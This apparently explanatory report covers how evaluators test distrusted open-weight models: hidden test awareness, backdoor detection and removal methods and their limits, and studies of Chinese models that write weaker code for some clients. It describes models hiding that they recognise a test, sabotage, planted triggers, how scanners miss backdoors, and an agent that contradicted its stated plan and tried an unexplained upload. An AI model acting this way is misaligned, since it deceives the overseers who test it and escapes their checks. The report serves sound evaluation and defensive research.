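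Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it thought about being tested while working. Many developers therefore search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can also be misleading, citing UK AISI's results for two successive Claude models.

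| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An evaluator who looked only at the remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. Donnelly and colleagues also trained a Qwen model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. On a set of exam questions, the symbol appeared in 99.7 percent of answers, while the reasoning mentioned a test in only 17 percent. The lack of a remark was therefore weak evidence that the model hadn't recognised a test, and tools that read its internal activity didn't reliably detect this recognition either.

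Developers still use such remarks as a warning sign. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the company's model makes them in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar, except in tests where a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. A high rate is a good reason to distrust a test, but a low rate is weaker evidence that the test is realistic, especially if a hostile developer may have trained the model not to make such remarks.

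Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed behaviour, and others on open-weight models in which doing so had little effect. An artificial test can also make a fairly harmless model look dangerous. The model may behave worse in an obvious simulation because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a study of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to almost nothing when the tests were more realistic and had fewer nudges towards misbehaviour.

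### What realism can repair

Williams and colleagues make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation with an earlier model, deleting everything after one of the user's messages, and letting the new model answer. GPT-5.2 classified these as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. The hospital laboratory could do this with its programmers' past requests to another assistant, after removing passwords and patient data. If it has too few requests, it can add public conversations, though in OpenAI's experiments these predicted real behaviour less accurately.

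Agents are harder to test this way because they rely on responses from old files and websites. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original session record, the program code from that time, past tool results, and read-only access to live network services. A model trying to tell real sessions from imitations then did no better than chance. Without these resources, the imitations had fooled it only 11.6 percent of the time. When testing a distrusted model, the laboratory should leave out the live network services, even if this makes the imitation less convincing.

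A realistic setting can't hide a task that is suspicious in itself. *Improving Evaluation Realism* cites earlier work that distinguishes two causes of test awareness, a poor simulation and the task itself. If the assistant finds an unlocked password file while a stranger is asking for patient data, it may suspect a test even on a real hospital computer. The laboratory can use fewer such coincidences and place them deep inside long, ordinary jobs. It can also ask a trusted model which of its test records look artificial, since the distrusted model might lie.

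Realistic tests can still miss rare triggers. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million. By the formula above, the chance of missing it is about 90 percent. Replaying the programmers' old requests also tests only the clients and dates that those requests mention, so the laboratory still has to vary these details itself.

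## Examining the weights for backdoors

The hospital laboratory's search for triggers relied mostly on the assistant's answers. Because the laboratory also has the weights, it can compare them with those of another model, use a program to search for inputs that cause unusual responses, and examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Some of these methods have exposed backdoors that question-and-answer tests would probably have missed.

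TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested many of these methods in a public competition. In each round, research teams built detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen, some clean and some with a planted backdoor. One of the main scores was the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

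### Comparing the weights

If the laboratory has the original weights, a program can subtract them from a copy's weights to show where the two differ and by how much. This helps identify what a third party changed in the copy, but it reveals little about the purpose of the change. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared a small Llama model with three altered copies, two with backdoors and one with only harmless extra training. The comparison flagged all three. On its scale for extreme changes, the copy backdoored by fine-tuning scored 14.6 and the harmless copy scored 14.1.

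When there is no original model to compare with the suspect, a detector can learn from examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, describes a method that starts with the weights of many models, each labelled clean or backdoored. A program picks the 1,000 or so weights whose values best separate the two groups, then fits a formula that turns those values into a suspicion score for a new model. The method is fast because it never runs the suspect model, but it assumes that the suspect resembles the examples.

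| TrojAI round | What the models did | AUC of this method | AUC of the best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Found objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classified images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Found objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Controlled an agent in a simulated world | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answered questions about a text | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Controlled an agent in a simulated world | 0.89 | 1.00 |

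The method went from nearly perfect in round 10 to little better than guessing in round 13, although the task was the same. Round 10 used two model designs and one dataset, which favoured detectors that learn from examples, whereas round 13 mixed designs and datasets. To train such a detector, the hospital laboratory would need dozens of models built like its assistant, many of them with the kind of backdoor this developer would choose, and nobody has such a collection. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis gets much worse on large models, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

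The scores in the table come from a version that first subtracts a clean reference model. Without that step, the AUC for question answering fell from 0.97 to 0.90. Another TrojAI method makes its own comparison models by training several "students" to imitate the suspect model, then checks how they differ from it. Reese and colleagues call this one of the most successful approaches when data is scarce, though it would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

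The false-alarm rate depends on how high a score the evaluator requires before calling a model backdoored, so an AUC alone does not determine it. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a persistent challenge throughout the programme.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction starts with a model's response and searches for the input that causes it. When a model sorts images or texts into a few categories, a program can search each category for a small addition that makes the model assign every input to that category. If one category needs a much smaller addition than the rest, that addition may be the trigger. A language model has no short list of categories to check, and its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, so trying every phrase is impractical.

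A TrojAI team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts avoided this problem with BAIT, which looks for the malicious response instead of the trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with one fixed sentence learns that sentence unusually well. When given an ordinary prompt followed by the sentence's first token, the model tends to supply the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts, and flags the model if one token leads to the same continuation across the prompts with very high probability.

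BAIT got a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the language-model round, on models with 7 billion parameters. That round included only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time, but a backdoor that works half the time is still useful to an attacker who can try again. The organisers later ran the best detectors from four teams, all with perfect scores, on 12 models chosen to include less reliable backdoors. The worst result was close to guessing, though 12 models give only a rough estimate.

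Microsoft researchers built a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant their backdoor and can be induced to repeat them. The scanner has four steps.

1. It gives the model only the text that its chat template puts before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied outputs.
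2. It collects fragments that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to further questions.

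The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hateful sentence, and the scanner found a working trigger for 36 of those. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, which is close to what the hospital laboratory fears. The scanner succeeded with five. In one case it found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

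In the test for fixed sentences, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the calculation used earlier for clean test results, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on many of their backdoored models. It detected 43 to 92 percent of them, depending on the model family, and did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models.

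The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger, but its last step needs a way to measure harm. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that searches for known weaknesses. The laboratory would need a different measure for an assistant that leaks passwords. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the method works best if the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

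Microsoft's scanner also depends on the model repeating its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this premise on a model whose backdoor reacted to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. The test didn't include Microsoft's full scanner, but a trigger that consists of a topic and a tone has no fixed phrase for the model to repeat.

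Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the evaluator already knows the harmful action and only wants to know what sets it off. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probing internal activity

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. An evaluator can record these for two sets of texts and calculate which combination of activations best separates the sets. This formula, called a linear probe, gives a score for any new text. If the sets contrast harmful with harmless behaviour, a high score may mean that the model is about to misbehave.

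Matsuoka cites work on sleeper-agent models in which such probes reached an AUC above 0.99, even when the researchers built them from general-purpose text pairs that did not contain the trigger. But a probe detects misbehaviour only as it is about to happen, so it has nothing to detect if the trigger never comes up during the test. It would therefore be more useful to the hospitals as a monitor on the installed assistant than to the laboratory as a scanner. The laboratory would also have trouble checking that the probe works, because that requires a triggered example.

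Reese and colleagues found that probes often work best in the early to middle layers of a language model, and that their accuracy depended heavily on how the malicious response was introduced in training. Matsuoka warns that a developer could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

Researchers can also split the activations into thousands of features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at the French institute Inria used it on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so an evaluator who turned off the most obvious feature might leave the backdoor working. Unlike the laboratory, the team also knew the triggers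 in advance.

### A scanner that combines the methods

Tanveer's scanner combined weight comparison, a search for trigger tokens, activation probes and an automatic check of the outputs for suspicious requests, such as a request to start a program. It could return a verdict of "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". The wider study covered 18 models with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters, and Tanveer evaluated the scanner on a separate set of 22 model files, 5 with backdoors and 17 without.

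The scanner labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and labeled the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". The "backdoored" label was therefore informative, but the "suspicious" label was of little use to an evaluator. Rare and special tokens cause odd activity in ordinary models too, which explains many of the warnings.

Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using some of these files, so it may do worse on new ones. The scanner also gives its strongest verdict only when an output contains a recognisable harmful action. An assistant whose backdoor merely leaves a flaw in one client's login page might never produce one.

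### What these trials leave out

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in these trials themselves, mostly by giving a finished model a little extra training. They can score a detector because they know the right answer, but these backdoors may be easier to find than a developer's. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through fine-tuning on examples. Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI did not cover.

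A hostile developer controls all of training and can include the unwanted behaviour from the start, so the laboratory may have no clean version to use as a reference. If the developer has published an earlier version, it may have the same backdoor, and subtracting one set of weights from the other would cancel the backdoor out. The developer can also run the published scanners on the model before release, as it could with the scanners for pickle files.

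Detectors often fail on unfamiliar models even when nobody is trying to evade them. TrojAI's detectors tended to overfit to a particular round, and many were sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team, though results on unfamiliar data varied.

A positive result is much more useful than a negative one. If the laboratory reconstructs a phrase that makes the assistant write insecure login pages, anyone with the same weights can type the phrase and see the effect. If a scanner finds nothing, the assistant may still have a backdoor unlike those in the trials.

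### Backdoors that nobody planted

Finding a working trigger does not show that somebody planted it. A model may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating grass with cows, and respond to it much as it would to a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues found that these natural backdoors often caused false positives.

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for natural backdoors, which nobody planted, in six code models across 44 combinations of model, task and target output. They used trigger reconstruction and found that natural backdoors were common. For example, a variable name that appears mostly in safe code may lead a model to overlook a security hole. Natural triggers were less effective than planted ones, but inputs containing them were harder to distinguish from ordinary inputs using the model's internal activity.

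Biased training data was one cause, and the same natural trigger could work on several models trained on the same data. The laboratory could therefore try any reconstructed trigger on a trusted model. If the trigger works there too, shared data is a likely explanation. If it doesn't, the laboratory still cannot conclude that the developer planted it, because the two models may have learned from different data.

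*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that defenders will get too many false positives unless they know what the attacker wants. For example, a normal model answers in Spanish if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a text. This mechanically resembles a backdoor, and every model responds to countless similar instructions. The Microsoft scanner produced no false positives on 13 models, which is some evidence that the essay's conclusion is too strong, but even that scanner relies on a measure chosen for a particular kind of harm. The laboratory should therefore decide which behaviours would matter to a hospital before it starts scanning.

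### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Srivastava's results on hidden triggers left open what an evaluator with the weights could find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) had already partly answered this question by proving two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

The first construction works on any classifier, but only against evaluators who cannot look inside the model. It uses digital signatures to make finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original as hard as forging a signature. Someone with the developer's secret key can produce such inputs easily.

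The second result covers evaluators who have the complete model and its training data. Let *D* be any test that runs in a feasible time and outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Then

$$
\left|\Pr[D(f_{\text{backdoored}})=1]-\Pr[D(f_{\text{clean}})=1]\right|\le \operatorname{negl}(n)
$$

where *f* is the model, *n* sets the level of security, and the right side shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of *n*. Any feasible test therefore raises the alarm almost as often on clean models as on backdoored ones. The developer trains on the agreed data in the normal way and tampers only with the random numbers that the training uses.

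The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, related to those behind some modern encryption, have no efficient solution. It also covers only simple models in which most of the weights are random and training adjusts only the last step. Today's language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of them. The theorem does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the hospital's assistant, or that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. But if its assumptions hold, no scanner can be reliable for every possible model, however good its results on planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues say that future defences still have to address cryptographically secure backdoors.

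### Removing a backdoor

If the laboratory otherwise likes the assistant, it might try to remove the suspected backdoor. Once it has reconstructed a trigger, it can train the model to ignore it. A TrojAI team did this with language models from earlier rounds and cut the trigger's success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 percent.

Other methods do not need the original trigger. Selective Amnesia, from another TrojAI team, retrains a model on wrong answers until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then teaches it the normal task again. Matsuoka reports that backdoor removal also improved when researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while training it to behave well. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for words that act like triggers, finds the neurons that respond to them and switches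 those neurons off. On six open-weight models, switching off only 0.1 percent of the neurons reduced the backdoors' success rate by more than 95 percent while keeping about 97 percent of normal performance.

A backdoor can still be usable after its success rate is cut by 95 percent. In a preliminary experiment, one of the researchers' triggers got a model to answer 70 percent of harmful requests. A 95 percent reduction would lower that to 3.5 percent, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

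The researchers could measure this remainder because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers, but the laboratory can't measure what remains of a backdoor whose trigger it has never found. Even if it removes one backdoor completely, the developer may have planted another. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, and none of the methods they tested can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

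Treatment also changes the weights, so the files no longer match the hashes in the laboratory's records. The laboratory would have to retest the altered assistant as a new model.

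## What published tests of distrusted models found

Nearly all published tests of models from distrusted developers concern Chinese open-weight models. Government institutes measured what the models can do, how easily outsiders can manipulate them and how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's views. Three companies tested whether models write less secure code for some clients than for others, and reported that several do. None of these tests has shown that a developer planted a backdoor.

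### What the government institutes tested

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The evaluation was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it showed "American AI dominates", so the sponsor had an interest in the result.

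The largest differences were in security. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads while working. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

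A hijacked agent obeys whoever wrote the hidden text, so the result shows that the model is easy to manipulate but not that DeepSeek made it that way on purpose. Weak safety training alone could explain it. A hostile developer could still exploit the weakness by putting instructions on a web page, without having planted anything in the weights.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American ones. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and reported that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English. A developer may well intend such a slant, but it isn't a backdoor, because anyone can find it by asking political questions.

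The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, covered only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. UK AISI and CAISI caution that the network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, though the institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Scores like these can help the hospital laboratory decide how strong a sandbox it needs, but they don't show whether a model would attack without being told to.

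| Evaluation | Capability | Hijacking by outsiders | Help with harmful requests | Political slant | Search for a planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | None reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking only | Not reported | Hacking only | Not reported | None reported |

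CAISI has tested other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and the summer of 2026. It also says Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from the British institute. More recently, NIST, which houses CAISI, called a model from the Chinese company Zhipu the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

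### Three studies of code written for different clients

The company studies tested something closer to what the hospital laboratory fears, because they used paired prompts that differed only in who the code was for. The first was CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton followed with tests in May 2026, described in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). In October, the AI company Hirundo published *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a study of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder.

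| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company sells | Security software | AI evaluation and government technology work | Testing and modification of open-weight models |
| Models and access | The full DeepSeek-R1, from its weights, and several others | Four Chinese models and one American, through hosted services and local copies | One version of Qwen3-Coder, from its weights |
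| Size | 250 replies for each description of the client | 3,389 runs, of which 1,016 received a vulnerability score | 190 apps for each named client |
| How it judged the code | A language model scored it | Several independent methods | Ready-made attacks on the running app |
| Main result | 27.2% vulnerable for an industrial control system in Tibet, 19% with no client named | Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose 130% for a US federal agency | 70% open to attack for a US defence contractor, 59% for a Chinese one |

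All three companies could gain customers from an alarming result. That is a good reason to look for independent replications, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### CrowdStrike and a failed replication

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, combining each with 121 descriptions of the client and running every combination five times. Some descriptions named a company or a kind of organisation, and others added a place or a group, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. A language model scored the code, and a person scored 85 of the replies to check it. The scoring model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

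In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a web application for a Uyghur community. It built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. The researchers repeated the experiment several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

The main figure is uncertain. If both rates come from 250 replies, a gap as large as that between 19 and 27.2 percent would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. CrowdStrike compared 120 descriptions with the baseline, so chance alone would produce three or four such gaps, and the company doesn't mention correcting for this. This calculation treats the replies as independent, and comparing the same task with and without the client might give a more precise answer. The stronger evidence is that the phrases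 with significant effects included Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, since an effect due to chance would be just as likely to appear for a retail company.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, pointed out that CrowdStrike doesn't say how the model did with other industrial control systems. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the increase came from mentioning Tibet and how much from mentioning industrial control.

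In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz, a researcher in an AI safety training programme, and a colleague tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding. They ran 20 tasks five times under each of three conditions, two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, and saw no noticeable difference. They got the same result with a simpler yes-or-no judge, and with 282 samples from a public security test that uses a code scanner instead of a language model.

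The replication is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it may seem. If the true rates were 19 and 27.2 percent, a test with 100 replies for each trigger would have had only about a 28 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The two teams also seem to have measured different things, because the replication rated about 85 percent of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The replication team warns that it has no security background and that CrowdStrike left out details it needed.

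### Booz Allen's five models

Booz Allen compared four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) with the American model Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt said it was for a US federal agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by far the most, and the other two models' scores rose by 20 and 5 percent. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score overall, below Claude's.

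Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* shows that only 1,016 of the more than 2,800 trials cited in the main report received a vulnerability score, because the models often refused. An even split would give about 200 scored runs per model, or less than one for each combination of the eight tasks and 27 client descriptions. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so some combinations had more runs than others. The chart with the 130 percent increase doesn't include the number of runs it represents.

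The prompt named either a US federal agency or no client at all, so the comparison also can't show whether a model responded to the client being American or to it being a government. A model might write a more complicated program for any government. Booz Allen's list of client descriptions includes a Chinese central government agency, which would have been a better comparison, but the published charts don't show that result. Other tests used longer descriptions of the user, but only the American one, not the neutral one, mentioned strict security standards, so those tests can't separate the effect of the user's nationality from the effect of the instructions.

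Booz Allen also asked the models for tools to help US agencies with matters sensitive to Beijing, and for matching tools aimed at Russia. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". This is hard to reconcile with the company's chart, which shows average refusal rates for China-related tasks ranging from 8 percent for DeepSeek to 80 percent for MiniMax.

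The company recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, but it doesn't claim to have found a backdoor. It says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

### Hirundo's 11 percentage points

Hirundo gave Qwen3-Coder one task, to build a web service where users sign up, log in and store private text. It varied the prompt to name a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor, a Hong Kong democracy group, a football fan club or nobody. It then used BaxBench, a public benchmark, to run and attack each app. An app counted as vulnerable if at least one attack succeeded.

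Hirundo's headline says that apps for the American contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable. This is a ratio, and the difference in percentage points is smaller:

$$
\frac{0.70}{0.59}\approx 1.19 \qquad\qquad 0.70-0.59=0.11
$$

With 190 apps for each contractor, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{190}+\frac{0.59\times 0.41}{190}}\approx 0.096
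$$

The true gap could therefore be from about 1 to 21 percentage points, and the true ratio from about 1.02 to 1.38. If the client made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 2.5 percent of the time. The uncertainty depends on the 190 apps in each group. Luria writes that Hirundo had the model build the app "thousands of times", which is the total for all clients and two versions of the model.

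Hirundo reported two more gaps. About 47 percent of the Hong Kong group's apps let any user read everyone else's private text, compared with about 37 percent of the neutral ones, according to Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*. When the prompt also asked for secure code, 74 percent of the American contractor's apps were open to attack, compared with 59 percent of the neutral ones, though this comparison used only 70 apps for the contractor and 140 neutral ones. Each gap would arise by chance about 2 or 3 percent of the time.

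These odds assume that Hirundo chose its comparisons in advance. Three named clients and a neutral group give six pairs, so two kinds of flaw allow 12 comparisons, without counting the security instruction. If those were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5 percent test by luck would be about 46 percent. Three gaps in the direction earlier studies suggested are harder to dismiss than one, but a strict correction for those three alone would require odds below 1.7 percent for each, and none meets that threshold.

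The choice of task also limits the result. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that Hirundo tried 11 tasks on a small scale and kept the one with the clearest gap. The gap on a typical task is probably smaller, though the selection doesn't exaggerate the gap on the chosen task if the main test used only new apps. Hirundo also attacked every app that ran, including ones that would have failed BaxBench's full check of whether they work.

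For the hospital laboratory, the gap may matter less than the apps' overall quality. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed more than half the time, so anyone using the model would need other checks anyway.

As of November 1, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no reply from the Qwen team. Antipov wrote on October 29 that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. The weights and the benchmark are public, so anyone could repeat the comparison. They would need about 300 apps per contractor for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 11 points.

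### Rival explanations

If new tests confirmed the gap, the hospital laboratory would know that the client's name affects the code, but not why. The effect alone would be enough reason to check that code more carefully or choose another model.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody trained the model to weaken code for certain clients | Flaws that serve the developer's purposes, and examples of them in the training data | Training data, intermediate versions of the model, internal records or witnesses |
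| Political training had a side effect | Worse code for any client that the training portrays badly, with no such examples in the data | Giving a clean model only political training, then repeating the coding test |
| The wording of the prompt matters | A gap that changes with the phrasing, or appears for any country's military | Many phrasings, and clients from other countries |
| Chance | A gap that disappears in new apps | A larger repeat, with the comparisons chosen in advance |

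The results fit poorly with the idea that the flaws were deliberately designed. The backdoored agents in *SilentCall* misbehaved on nearly every request that contained the trigger. Of the apps Qwen3-Coder wrote for the American contractor, 70 percent were open to attack, compared with 59 percent of those it wrote for the Chinese one. The most common flaw was a failure to check whether the private text belonged to the user requesting it. Any attacker can exploit that flaw, so it gives Alibaba no special access. But a hostile developer who wanted to avoid blame might prefer a small increase in ordinary mistakes, and none of the three studies rules this out.

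CrowdStrike thinks a side effect of political training is more plausible. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". A model trained to follow them might learn to associate a group such as Falun Gong with bad things in general, and then do worse work for it. Researchers call this spillover from narrow training "emergent misalignment". DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the weights without an outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

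In the failed replication, DeepSeek-R1 solved ordinary programming problems normally even when the prompts were strongly hostile to the Party, which is some evidence against a general decline in quality. If the side effect exists, it may be limited to security or to certain tasks.

Hirundo tried to test the political explanation directly by retraining Qwen3-Coder to remove the Party's influence and repeating the experiment. According to Antipov, the retraining did not use programming tasks or the client descriptions. The retrained model's apps were open to attack 56 percent of the time for the American contractor and 55 percent for the Chinese one. Luria concludes that the political training caused the gap and that removing it closed the gap.

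The data support this less firmly than Luria suggests. The gap between the two contractors shrank from 11 points to 1, but the margin of error on that change is about 14 points. By the same calculation, the Hong Kong gap shrank by more than chance would easily explain. Retraining also made the code safer for both contractors, so it may have changed more than the model's politics. A successful repair doesn't show how the fault got there, since the same retraining might also disrupt a fault that a developer had planted.

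Hirundo says in an appendix that its study can't show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. But its main article compares such models to sleeper agents and calls the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results "early evidence of backdoors", although CrowdStrike considers deliberate training unlikely and Booz Allen says it has no proof.

Wording probably explains part of the results. Hirundo's two contractors are a good comparison because only the country differs. The Hong Kong comparison is weaker because a democracy group differs from a football fan club in many ways. After the retraining, one significant gap remained between the American contractor and the neutral clients, and Hirundo suggests that the effect had moved from the country to the type of organisation. The company used only one phrase for each named client, so trying a few rewordings would be an easy next test.

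### An upload to Beijing

An October 2026 incident shows how hard it is to infer intent, even from an action that looks like spying. The Canadian AI company Cohere was testing another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on writing a rule to detect malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed a folder, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test text to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection.

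Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate, and outside researchers thought it was more likely a quirk of training. It occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, so an evaluator who made 10,000 calls would have had less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it.

Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own tests, which found that the upload destinations varied (Wes, 2026, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*). A developer who wanted to steal data would need the model to send it somewhere the developer could read it. If the destinations vary and have no link to the developer, it seems more likely that the model learned the habit from examples in its training data. To settle the matter, an evaluator would have to find out who controls the addresses and whether the model ever sends anything valuable.

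### Testing by origin or by a common standard

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Over seven months they had requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, received classified briefings and reviewed published research. The committees warn that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

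The company studies give some support for this. A benchmark whose prompts never name a client can't show whether the client's name affects a model's output. Automatic code scanners may not help either. The one Hirundo ran flagged two of 1,840 apps, while BaxBench's attacks succeeded against 1,144. But the same evaluations would miss the same kind of difference in an American model, which might, for example, write worse code for a Chinese ministry. Booz Allen tested only one American model and Hirundo tested none, so their studies don't show how common such differences are.

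A Just Security article makes a good argument for giving every developer's models the same tests. It proposes standards that would apply to any model, "large or small, open-weight or closed, American or foreign", and argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. It estimates that $60 million a year could pay for regular government testing, including of Chinese models, and predicts that no current Chinese model would pass.

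A common standard could set limits on hijacking, compliance with malicious requests, and differences between named clients. The article also lists backdoors as something such tests could measure, but a clean result can't rule out a backdoor.

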